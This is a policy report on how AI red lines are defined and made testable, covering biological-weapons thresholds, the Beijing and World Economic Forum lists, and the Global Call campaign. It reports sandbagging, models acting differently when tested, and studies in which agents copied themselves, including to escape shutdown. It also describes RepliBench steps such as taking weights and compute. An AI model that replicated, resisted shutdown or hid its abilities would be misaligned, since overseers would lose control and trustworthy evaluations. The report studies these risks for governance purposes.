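# How to select concrete AI red lines: criteria, workshops and disputed thresholds

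## What a red line is, and the steps from a warning to a testable rule

In AI governance, a red line is a prohibition on an AI use, behaviour or capability that the people proposing it consider unacceptable. Scientists, campaign groups, companies and governments have all proposed red lines. These cover uses such as governments scoring citizens by their conduct, behaviours such as AI systems copying themselves without permission, and capabilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A proposed red line usually starts as just a warning, without specifying which test a developer should run or which result should lead a regulator to stop a release. Someone has to settle both before anyone can comply with the prohibition or violate it, and much of the argument over red lines is about how to settle them.

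### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

A use red line bans something people do with AI. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, bans public social scoring. The offence is using software to score citizens, not having software that could do so. A behaviour red line bans something an AI system does, whether or not a person asked for it, such as copying itself to another machine without authorisation. A capability red line bans building or releasing a system that can do a given thing, whether or not it ever does it. An example would be a ban on releasing any model that could talk a novice through producing a pathogen.

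Whether a red line restricts use, behaviour or capability determines who is responsible for complying, and when. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell and eight other members of a Forum council on AI, says that use red lines would typically work after the fact, through penalties. Behaviour red lines can also work in advance, through requirements on how engineers design the system. A capability red line has to work in advance, because building or releasing the model is itself the breach.

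### Thresholds

People often confuse red lines with thresholds, a related idea. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper written partly by OECD staff, defines a threshold as a point, fixed in advance, above which additional mitigations (roughly, safeguards) become necessary.

A risk threshold is a limit stated as the probability and severity of harm. For example, a hypothetical rule might forbid any model from raising the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people by more than one in a hundred thousand. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which stated safeguards become necessary. In the Anthropic policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, a model that reaches this level poses meaningfully more risk under the existing safeguards, so the company has to upgrade them.

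A compute threshold is a limit stated as the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. *AI risk thresholds*, a policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, gives the two best-known figures, which are 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in a US executive order that was rescinded in January 2025. According to a commentary among artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a model that crosses the EU threshold is presumed to carry systemic risk. The law attaches duties to such models but does not prohibit crossing the threshold.

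Each measure has a weakness. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, points out that risk estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad plausible range, while a rule needs a specific threshold. Compute has served mostly as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, but it avoids the compounding uncertainties of likelihood estimates, and company policies mostly rely on it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that a capability test can show that a model has an ability without showing how probable or severe the resulting harm would be.

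### Two meanings of one term

Schuett and colleagues define a red line as a kind of threshold, namely a model capability that is unacceptable regardless of mitigations. They add that no definition of the term is universally accepted.

Campaigners use the term differently. The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a campaign launched in September 2025. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay supporting it on the OECD's AI policy site, defines red lines as specific, non-negotiable prohibitions on certain AI behaviours and uses, and does not include capabilities in the definition.

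The same model can cross a red line under one definition but not the other. A model that knows enough virology to help a terrorist, but refuses every such request, may already be over the line under the survey's definition, and no amount of refusal training would change that. Under the campaigners' definition, it is behaving as it should. Conversely, a chatbot of modest ability that claims to be human breaks a behaviour red line, even though a capability test would not flag any of its abilities.

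In practice, the boundary between prohibiting a use and prohibiting a capability blurs. The campaign essay demands that AI systems be unable, by design, to conduct public surveillance, and that developers prove compliance before deployment. This is close to a demand about capability, which may help explain why *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the international red lines debate as largely about capabilities, with developers having to show that a model lacks dangerous ones before it reaches the market. Many prohibitions already in law, however, concern uses, including the AI Act's bans on scraping facial images and on certain kinds of real-time biometric identification. Journalists use the term more loosely still. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* applies it to an agreement whose text never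 mentions red lines.

### Why the question became practical: Seoul, May 2024

That agreement came out of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu, made voluntary commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists them. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would count as "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to monitor how close their models came to those thresholds, and to explain how they had chosen them. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", the companies would not develop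 or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

A day later, ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks would be "severe" without appropriate mitigations, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. "Severe" was weaker wording than "intolerable", and the ministers did not promise to ban anything. Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they do not release a model, while countries would work out where risks become severe. China took part in the discussions but did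 not sign the statement.

Neither text contains any numbers. Companies and governments had accepted that limits should exist but had not yet decided what those limits were. The companies had also accepted that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model had breached one.

### Six steps, with biological weapons as the example

The work that remained is operationalisation, which means turning a general prohibition into a trigger, a test, a body that judges the result, and a consequence. It breaks down into six steps:

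1. Name the harm.
2. Choose what to prohibit: a use, a behaviour or a capability.
3. Choose a trigger, the observable event or test result that counts as reaching the threshold.
4. Set the level of the trigger.
5. Name who tests.
6. Fix the consequence.

AI help with biological weapons is a good example because both companies and governments put it on their lists early, and they agree on the danger but still have to choose where to draw the line.

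Naming the harm is harder than it looks, because it means choosing which weapons, which actors and what scale of damage to cover. The ministers in Seoul described the harm as meaningful assistance to non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, which leaves out states' own weapons programmes. Anthropic's policy covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), whereas Google's, as Raman and colleagues describe it, covered only biological attacks. On scale, California's Senate Bill 53, a law on developers of the most advanced models, concerns risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, Jackson and colleagues report. An attack that killed ten people and did little other damage would fall below that threshold.

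A use red line would forbid people to make biological weapons with AI. It would add little, since international law already prohibits these weapons and another prohibition is unlikely to deter a terrorist. The campaign essay instead has a behaviour red line, under which the system must refuse every request for help with biological weapons and must never give an unauthorised user detailed, actionable assistance. The word "unauthorised" leaves room for vaccine researchers, but someone must then decide who is authorised. The refusals must also withstand attempts to bypass them. Raman and colleagues judged in early 2025 that users could get round virtually all safeguards with jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) or remove them by fine-tuning (training the model further). They concluded that some thresholds should be set as if the model had no safeguards.

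That suggests a capability red line, which has its own drawback. Much of the knowledge is dual-use, so banning models that have it would also ban models that could help develop medicines. A rule for general-purpose models would also miss some specialised models. Raman and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which simple modifications to a drug-discovery model led it to generate 40,000 toxic molecules in less than six hours. That experiment involved chemistry, but a rule on biology would also have to specify which systems it covers.

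Testers must be able to observe the trigger before an attack. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, is quick and cheap. Having a red team of specialists probe the model interactively takes longer but is more accurate. Raman and colleagues favour screening with a benchmark first, then using a red team if the score is high. For CBRN risks they also recommend measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise have. In a simple uplift study, one group works with the model and the internet, another works with the internet alone, and the researchers compare their results.

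The designers of such a study must choose a baseline and participants. If they compare a new model with models already on the market, each release can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass, so the total risk climbs. Raman and colleagues therefore prefer to compare against internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals. The choice of participants matters because a model can help a novice a great deal while adding nothing for a virologist. Anthropic's threshold, in its 2025 wording, concerned people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, while OpenAI's levels also covered experts. Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum concede that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define for much the same reason, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge.

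The choice of test task also matters. In one study, models from 2023 fell short on a test that covered operational feasibility as well as knowledge. A rule triggered only by a quiz would have missed this. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) complained that as a red line becomes more concrete, it tracks the underlying risk less closely. He was talking about AI that improves itself, but the same problem applies to a pass mark on virology questions.

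The next step is to set the level, which is usually described as "meaningful", "significant" or "substantial". Jackson and colleagues accept that "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern, but find that it lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Raman and colleagues define "substantial" only as more than detectable.

Even with a numerical limit, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. In an invented example, a regulator sets the limit at 20 percentage points of uplift. In a trial with 50 people in each group, 15 succeed with the model and 9 without it, so the success rate rises from 18 to 30 per cent, an uplift of 12 points. With groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −5 to 29 points. The model passes if the rule uses the average, but fails if it uses the upper end of the interval. Raman and colleagues list both rules as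 options, and advise a larger study whenever the interval overlaps the limit. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to roughly 7 to 17 points and the model would pass under either rule. They also suggest leaving a margin of safety, with a threshold perhaps halfway to the ability of a human expert for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

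Few organizations can run tests like these. The testers need specialists who know how such weapons work, a version of the model that does not require jailbreaking, and some way to tell whether the model is deliberately underperforming. Developers have the necessary access to the model, but they also have an interest in the result. The Seoul companies promised to consider findings from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate", which left the final judgment to the companies. This had not changed much by October 2026. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary for Project Syndicate, observe that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between US companies and the government, seems to leave most safety testing to the laboratories. They put the annual budget of the main federal testing body at $15 million,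 compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Raman and colleagues ask that a threshold be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict, but checking this requires a second evaluator.

The last choice is what happens when a model reaches the level. Under Anthropic's definition, the company upgrades its safeguards and carries on. Under the Seoul commitments, a company stops only if no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold. Raman and colleagues also want some thresholds to lead to closer risk management rather than an immediate halt. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights it has published, so for an open-weight model the consequence has to take effect before release. If two rules on biological weapons share the same harm, test, level and tester, but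 one ends with "add safeguards and proceed" and the other with "do not release", only the second is a red line as Schuett and colleagues define the term.

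## Two expert lists: the Beijing statement of 2024 and the World Economic Forum paper of 2025

At a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, a group of Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five AI red lines. The meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell had started the previous October. A year later, Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum published nine candidate red lines, with criteria for judging them. Three dangers appear on both lists: AI systems that copy themselves, break into computers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The Beijing list mostly prohibits abilities, while the Forum list prohibits behaviour.

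### Five red lines from Beijing

At their first meeting, the scientists recommended "defining clear red lines". They wanted any system that crossed one to be terminated immediately, along with all its copies, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They set out the lines themselves in Beijing. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes a day of technical and policy discussion that ended in a consensus statement, and a second day on which the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. It mentions no vote or scoring.

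Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Russell among the signatories. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, said there was "remarkable agreement" on the red lines, Silicon UK reported. Agreement may have come more easily because the wording leaves the difficult quantities open. These are the five prohibitions in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

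- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should have the ability to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers exact copies and also new AI systems of similar or greater ability.
- **Power seeking.** No system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or break the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
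- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out a cyberattack on its own that leads to "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- **Deception.** No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross the other four lines.

Three of the five red lines forbid what a system is "able to" do, which makes them capability red lines. The weapons line limits uplift, because it concerns the ability of the people using the system. Only the power-seeking line is purely about what the system does.

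Prohibiting an ability suits what the signatories wanted from developers, because a developer can test for an ability before anyone has come to harm. The signatories put the onus on developers to demonstrate that a system will not cross the lines, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, and they wanted methods for this in place before there was a meaningful risk of a breach. The disadvantage, as with dual-use knowledge of biology, is that the prohibition also blocks legitimate uses. A bank might want a system that can mount a serious cyberattack to test its own defences, and the Beijing wording makes no exception for it.

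The deception line protects the tests on which the other four depend. If a system can hide its capabilities, a clean test result means little. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 frontier systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 shows that some models can deliberately underperform in tests ("sandbagging") when told to. The institute also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming on its own initiative, though a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

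Because the prohibition is on the ability to deceive, the instructed underperformance counts as evidence that some models are at least close to the line, even though those transcripts would contain no detected breach of a ban on deceptive behaviour. It is still unclear whether the models can do it "consistently". The signatories did not define that word, nor did they define "unduly", "substantially" or "serious".

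Summaries of the list changed its meaning further. The organisers described it as a ban on developing systems that "can" seek power, although the statement prohibits actions rather than capabilities. They also said it banned systems that enable cyberattacks, which would include tools for human hackers. The statement covers only attacks that a system carries out autonomously. Gardels used the same broader description a few months later in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

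The signatories took the first two of the six steps from a general prohibition to a testable rule by naming the harms and choosing what to prohibit. They also outlined an enforcement scheme in which governments would register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, and a country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its rules. They did not specify which test result would count as a breach.

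The third dialogue, held in Venice later in 2024, made some progress on this. Gardels reports that participants proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. Models below these levels would need only limited testing. Developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. This resembles the margin of safety that Raman and colleagues recommend, because the duties begin before the model reaches the prohibited level.

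The kind of red line changed at the fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that participants called for global red lines that were verifiable and "behavioral". The fifth dialogue, held in London in 2026, focused on two dangers from the original list, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. The signatories warned that non-state actors with minimal technical skill would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

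### The World Economic Forum's criteria and candidates

Russell and his co-authors based red lines on behaviour rather than capability in a World Economic Forum paper in March 2025, four months before the Shanghai meeting. They cite the Beijing statement as a similar idea. In one of their examples, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) must not spy on people through their webcams, however useful the footage would be to its user.

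The World Economic Forum paper of 2025 proposes three criteria for a red line. Clarity means that people can define and measure the prohibited behaviour. Obvious unacceptability means that a violation causes severe harm and plainly conflicts with social norms. Universality means that the prohibition applies consistently across contexts, places and times. Some candidate red lines meet only half of a criterion. Most people dislike being deceived by a machine posing as a person, for instance, but a chatbot that does so in a single customer-service call causes little harm.

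The authors also want compliance to be "non-trivial", meaning that a simple filter on the system's output should not be enough. Developers should have to do more, such as monitor the whole system and test it rigorously.

They then list nine candidates. They stress that listing a behaviour does not mean they advocate regulating it, or that any AI system has already engaged in it. They consider all nine behaviours clearly undesirable but concede that some fall short of the criteria, and give three examples. The table below applies the criteria to all nine. "Authors" marks the verdicts that Russell and his colleagues gave. The other verdicts are this report's own, based on the wording of each candidate, and several are open to argument.

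| AI systems must not... | Clarity | Obvious unacceptability | Universality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| autonomously copy themselves | Partial: "copy" is fairly easy to define, "autonomously" is not | Partial: the copying may do no damage by itself | Good, if approved copying is exempt |
| break into computer systems | Good: the owner usually either gave permission or did not | Good: a crime in most countries | Good, apart from spying by states |
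| advise on weapons of mass destruction | Authors: falls short, because effective advice depends on the user's intent and knowledge | Good: the harm could be enormous | Good for biological and chemical weapons, less so for nuclear ones, which some states keep |
| physically attack humans | Good for deliberate attacks, partial for accidents | Good | Partial: the wording leaves room for military use |
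| impersonate a human | Good: a tester can check whether the system discloses what it is | Partial: many violations do little harm | Partial: fiction and role play may need exceptions |
| defame real people | Authors: falls short, because the law has grey areas | Partial: the damage ranges from slight to ruinous | Authors: falls short, because legal definitions differ |
| conduct unauthorised surveillance | Partial: "improper" monitoring needs a definition | Good for covert monitoring | Weak: countries differ on who may authorise it |
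| disclose private information | Partial: what is private depends on context | Partial: some leaks are minor | Weak: the wording defers to local law |
| discriminate | Partial: "inappropriate" bias needs a definition | Partial: the wording includes inadvertent bias, which may be slight | Authors: falls short, because protected categories vary |

Breaking into computer systems is the only candidate that does well on all three criteria. The Forum's ban on it is also better drafted than the Beijing line on cyberattacks, which requires someone to estimate the financial loss a system could cause and decide whether it would be serious. An AI agent that enters a single laptop without permission has crossed the Forum's line, even if it takes nothing.

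Weapons advice is a harder case because it has the worst potential harm of the candidates but fails on clarity. Dropping it for that reason would be a mistake, because drafters can often fix a lack of clarity, in this case by specifying the users, the baseline and the level of uplift. They can do much less about a lack of universality. Wording cannot make every country protect the same groups from discrimination, so a global red line on discrimination would have to either cover only the few forms that nearly all countries condemn or set a standard that many governments would reject.

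Unlike the other criteria, the demand for non-trivial compliance favours prohibitions that are hard to keep. The authors include it because they want red lines to raise the standard of safety engineering. They hope developers will have to give high-confidence guarantees, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do, and they call formal proof the gold standard. On that view, a ban on impersonating humans is a doubtful choice, since an honest company could go a long way towards compliance by putting a notice on the screen. A legislator whose only aim was to stop the impersonation would see that ease of compliance as an advantage.

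Like the campaign essay's call for proof before deployment, the demand can turn a behaviour red line into a capability red line. If no developer could prove that a language model would never give effective advice on weapons, the prohibition would amount to a ban on releasing language models. The authors themselves mention concerns about whether compliance is technically feasible.

The Forum list leaves out three things that the Beijing scientists wanted to prohibit: seeking power, deceiving overseers, and self-improvement, which has since become a candidate in its own right. The paper does not explain why. Power seeking would do badly on clarity, since someone would have to decide how much influence is undue. Deceiving overseers would be difficult to measure, because overseers would find no evidence of it if a system did it well. Selecting for clarity therefore counts against the dangers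 that are hardest to observe.

### Whether AI systems have crossed the self-replication line

Self-replication is on both lists, and researchers have tested for it repeatedly. They disagree about whether AI systems have crossed this red line, partly because their tests measure different things.

In December 2024, four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had already crossed the red line on self-replication (Pan, Dai and colleagues, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They used Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion. They chose models that anyone can download because a commercial model such as OpenAI's o1 runs on its maker's servers. An agent built on o1 could copy its own software, but the copy would stop working if OpenAI switched off the server.

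The researchers connected each model to software that let it issue commands to a computer, instructed it to replicate itself as a running instance on the same device, and then left it alone. A trial counted as a success if the system produced a separate system that had the same functions and kept running. In ten trials each, the Llama system succeeded five times and the Qwen system nine times, and neither ever refused.

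With only ten trials, these rates are rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 24 to 76 per cent for the Llama system and about 60 to 98 per cent for the Qwen system. However, the exact rate may not matter for a prohibition on being "able to" replicate, since the Beijing statement sets no minimum success rate.

In March 2025, the group published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They tested 32 models, again with ten trials each, and concluded that 11 could replicate. Success rates rose with size, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. Since 10 per cent is one success in ten trials, the total of 11 depends on counting a single success as an ability. Fewer models would have qualified if the rule had required success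 in most trials.

OpenAI and Google had come to the opposite conclusion about stronger models. According to Pan and colleagues, the companies tested skills that replication requires, found that their models could do only a few of the main subtasks, and rated the risk as minimal. The Fudan researchers object that the companies did not publish enough detail about the software they connected to their models for others to reproduce the results. They also argue that their own test is harder because it covers the whole replication process.

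It was easier in another way, though, because the systems in the first study had access to their own files and permission to use the machine. A system trying to spread without its developer's consent would have neither. Ordinary software can also copy itself, so the trials mainly show that the models could plan a long task and recover from errors. That is significant, but it falls short of showing that a system could escape human control.

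The UK AI Security Institute tests more of the abilities an escape would require. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations, and the institute has tracked results over time on 11 of them. They cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and staying there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

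The 60 per cent figure is not the models' chance of replicating in the real world, because the tasks are simplified and separate, whereas a real attempt would involve completing several in sequence without anyone noticing. A system with a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. The models also did worse on the later stages, which involved replicating onto new machines and keeping access to them. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence that any had tried spontaneously. These results are more than a year old, and newer models would probably score higher.

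Other researchers have tested what systems do when nobody mentions copying. In the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), testers gave agents ordinary work on a cluster of servers to see whether heavy demand or a shortage of resources would lead them to replicate without being told to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) argues that a high success rate at replication is not the same as a high risk of it. The paper measures how often, and how severely, more than 20 agents replicated out of control under realistic pressures, and concludes that the risk was widespread.

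Three months later, the institute reported that it had no evidence of spontaneous attempts. The two findings seem to conflict, but they are compatible if they concern different events. An agent that starts extra copies of itself because a website is busy has replicated without being asked, but it has not tried to escape. Whether it has crossed a red line depends on how the line is worded.

The Beijing wording has two readings. "Without explicit human approval and assistance" could mean that a system may copy itself only if it has both approval and assistance, or that the prohibition applies only when it has neither. The World Economic Forum paper refers to "unauthorized" self-replication in its introduction, but its candidate red line forbids systems to copy themselves "autonomously". The next table applies these wordings, and the institute's own definition of self-replication, to the first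 Fudan study and to the busy website, where the operator has told the agent to keep the site running and has not mentioned copies.

| Wording | Fudan's trials of 2024, where researchers gave the instruction | An agent that copies itself unasked to handle heavy traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, if a system needs both approval and assistance | Crossed: it had approval but no assistance | Crossed |
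| Beijing, if either one is enough | Not shown: it had approval | Crossed |
| Forum candidate: "autonomously" | Crossed if this means unaided, not if it means unasked | Crossed |
| Forum introduction: "unauthorized" | Not crossed | Depends on what the operator allows the agent to do |
| UK institute: "without being explicitly prompted" | Not crossed | Crossed |

The agent doing routine work breaches more of these wordings than the systems in the study that reported a breach do, which is a good reason to doubt that any of the five wordings is ready to become a rule. A workable version would have to exempt copying the operator permitted in advance. It would also have to specify whether the tester may tell the system to replicate, what the system has at the start, and how many successes count as a breach.

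The second Fudan study, however, included a scenario without an instruction to replicate. Pan and colleagues gave systems an unrelated task in a setting that revealed a plan to shut them down, and report cases in which a system copied itself elsewhere before the shutdown. Those cases would breach the institute's definition and both readings of the Beijing wording. But the researchers had built the scenario for this test, so a regulator would also have to decide whether a breach in a laboratory counts.

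If governments had enacted the Beijing wording as a ban on any system that can copy itself unaided, the releases of Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Qwen2.5 that September would both have been illegal. The test showing that the models could do this came in December, too late to recall either one. If the ban had covered only copying without a prompt, nothing in the December study would have made either release illegal.

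## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and the dispute over its examples

Experts wrote the Beijing and World Economic Forum lists but cannot make a prohibition binding, so the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines addressed governments. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Call on 22 September 2025 at a meeting for the 80th anniversary of the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed it, according to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signatories included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, which advises governments on AI; and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

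The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is less than 200 words long and does not name any specific red lines. The signatories list dangers that range from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, and warn that people may find it increasingly hard to keep meaningful control of AI. They urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They want the lines to be "clear and verifiable" and to build on existing frameworks and company commitments, so that all advanced developers answer to shared thresholds.

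The organisers' plan for the end of 2026 is more modest than their deadline. In the campaign's FAQ, they suggest that by then states could start work on a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes the red lines and invites negotiations, or ministers of willing states could issue a joint statement that opens talks on a treaty. Governments could follow this plan and still miss the deadline, because talks that open in December cannot produce working red lines the same month.

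### Why the text names no red lines

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director, explained the omission on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety post. He wrote that putting a specific red line in the text would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team was unsure how to word the lines, and he thought some of the candidate wordings would do more harm than good. He wanted a dedicated negotiation to settle the exact wording.

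The organisers also hesitated for a long time over the word "extinction", and left it out because, Segerie said, most of the heads of state and organisations would otherwise have refused to sign. They wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead. Losing control comes before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, and early conversations with signatories suggested that policymakers found it more concrete.

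Nobody can rerun the campaign with a blunter text, so this account is hard to check. A partial comparison is the 30-word statement that another group of public figures issued a month later, in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. CBS News reported that the preamble mentioned "potential human extinction". *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) reports that AI scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders signed it. So a text that proposes a specific ban and mentions extinction can attract famous names. But Segerie's claim was about former heads of state and organisations, so Prince Harry's signature does not test it.

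His account is plausible given who signed the Call. The signatories, who later numbered more than 300 people and 90 organisations, include PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. It is hard to imagine a specific limit on AI research that both would have endorsed.

### The eight examples

At the launch, the organisers listed eight examples in the FAQ, with a note that the campaign does not endorse any specific red line. The table sorts them by what they would restrict and shows what each leaves undefined.

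| Example | Kind of red line | What a regulator would still have to define |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Nuclear command and control:** no delegating launch authority or critical command decisions to AI | Use | Which decisions are "critical" |
| **Lethal autonomous weapons:** no weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability | Use | How much control is "meaningful" |
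| **Mass surveillance:** no AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | Use | How much monitoring is "mass" |
| **Human impersonation:** no systems that deceive users into believing they are dealing with a human | Use, though the system does the deceiving | Little, apart from exceptions such as fiction |
| **Malicious cyber use:** no uncontrolled release of offensive agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Capability | What makes a release "uncontrolled", and how much disruption counts |
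| **Weapons of mass destruction:** no deploying systems that facilitate their development or violate the biological and chemical weapons treaties | Capability | How much help counts as facilitating |
| **Autonomous self-replication:** no building or deploying systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation | Capability | Under what conditions the system must manage it, and how large an improvement is "significant" |
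| **Termination:** no building systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control | Capability | Who decides that people have lost control |

The FAQ lists the last four examples as red lines on "behaviors", which the organisers explain as "what the AI systems can do". Each would stop a developer from building or releasing a system because of what it can do, or because nobody can switch it off, so half of the examples are really capability red lines.

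The organisers chose examples that they say "can command broad international consensus", and they cite a precedent for several of them. The United States and China have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021. The self-replication example comes from the Beijing scientists, and the termination example from the Universal Guidelines for AI, which hundreds of experts supported in 2018. Choosing examples by precedent produces a list that diplomats will recognise, but it does little to ensure that anyone can test for a breach, because governments and experts can endorse a principle for years without agreeing on how to measure compliance.

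### The argument on LessWrong

The most detailed criticism came from Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong. Part of the exchange took place in *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, under posts by Segerie, who writes on LessWrong as Charbel-Raphael. Habryka was at first "overall glad" about the project but confused that a campaign for red lines had not proposed any that were red "in the sense of being bright clear lines". By the end of the exchange, he was much less confident that the project had been a good idea.

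Habryka complained that the Call was nearly empty and told readers little more than a hypothetical appeal for governments to reach an agreement on good AI governance by the end of 2026. Segerie replied that the signatories wanted something much narrower. They wanted an international agreement rather than a local law, and prohibitions rather than a duty to run some tests and carry on. He was right that this is a real position, because the United States opposed part of it that same week, when it rejected "centralized global governance" of AI at a UN Security Council session. But Habryka's complaint stands on one point, because the Call left open which prohibitions the agreement should contain.

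Habryka takes a red line to mean an identifiable threshold that triggers drastic regulatory action when crossed. He saw no such threshold in the self-replication example, because models keep improving on the relevant benchmarks and no point on the curve stands out. Segerie agreed that there was a grey area but did not think it mattered much. He argued that regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants had settled on a limit, such as a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and that it could have been ten times higher or lower, because the important thing was to have one.

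Segerie is right that a regulator can pick a defensible number without finding a natural break in the curve. The choice still matters, because each zero changes the expected number of disasters tenfold. If 50 AI models each carried a yearly risk of one in 10,000, the world could expect a catastrophe about once in 200 years. At one in 1,000, it would be about once in 20 years.

But Habryka was mainly asking for a trigger, and a risk level is no use without one. Aviation regulators have clearly defined events to count and decades of flight records. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, and CeSIA later described the state of the art in AI risk modelling as bad. Before choosing between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, someone has to specify what evidence would put a given model above or below either figure.

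Segerie proposed that the treaty contain the prohibitions and that a technical body write the tests and update them as the science changed. CeSIA's later proposals cite the EU as a model, because the code of practice under the AI Act is easier to revise than the Act itself. This division makes sense, since a test written into a treaty in 2026 could be obsolete before every country had ratified it. But it also gives the technical body a great deal of power. If a treaty forbids systems that "facilitate" weapons development without defining the term, the body could set the limit low enough to ban every current language model or high enough to ban none. Even if experts write the tests, negotiators would still have to decide roughly how much danger to prohibit.

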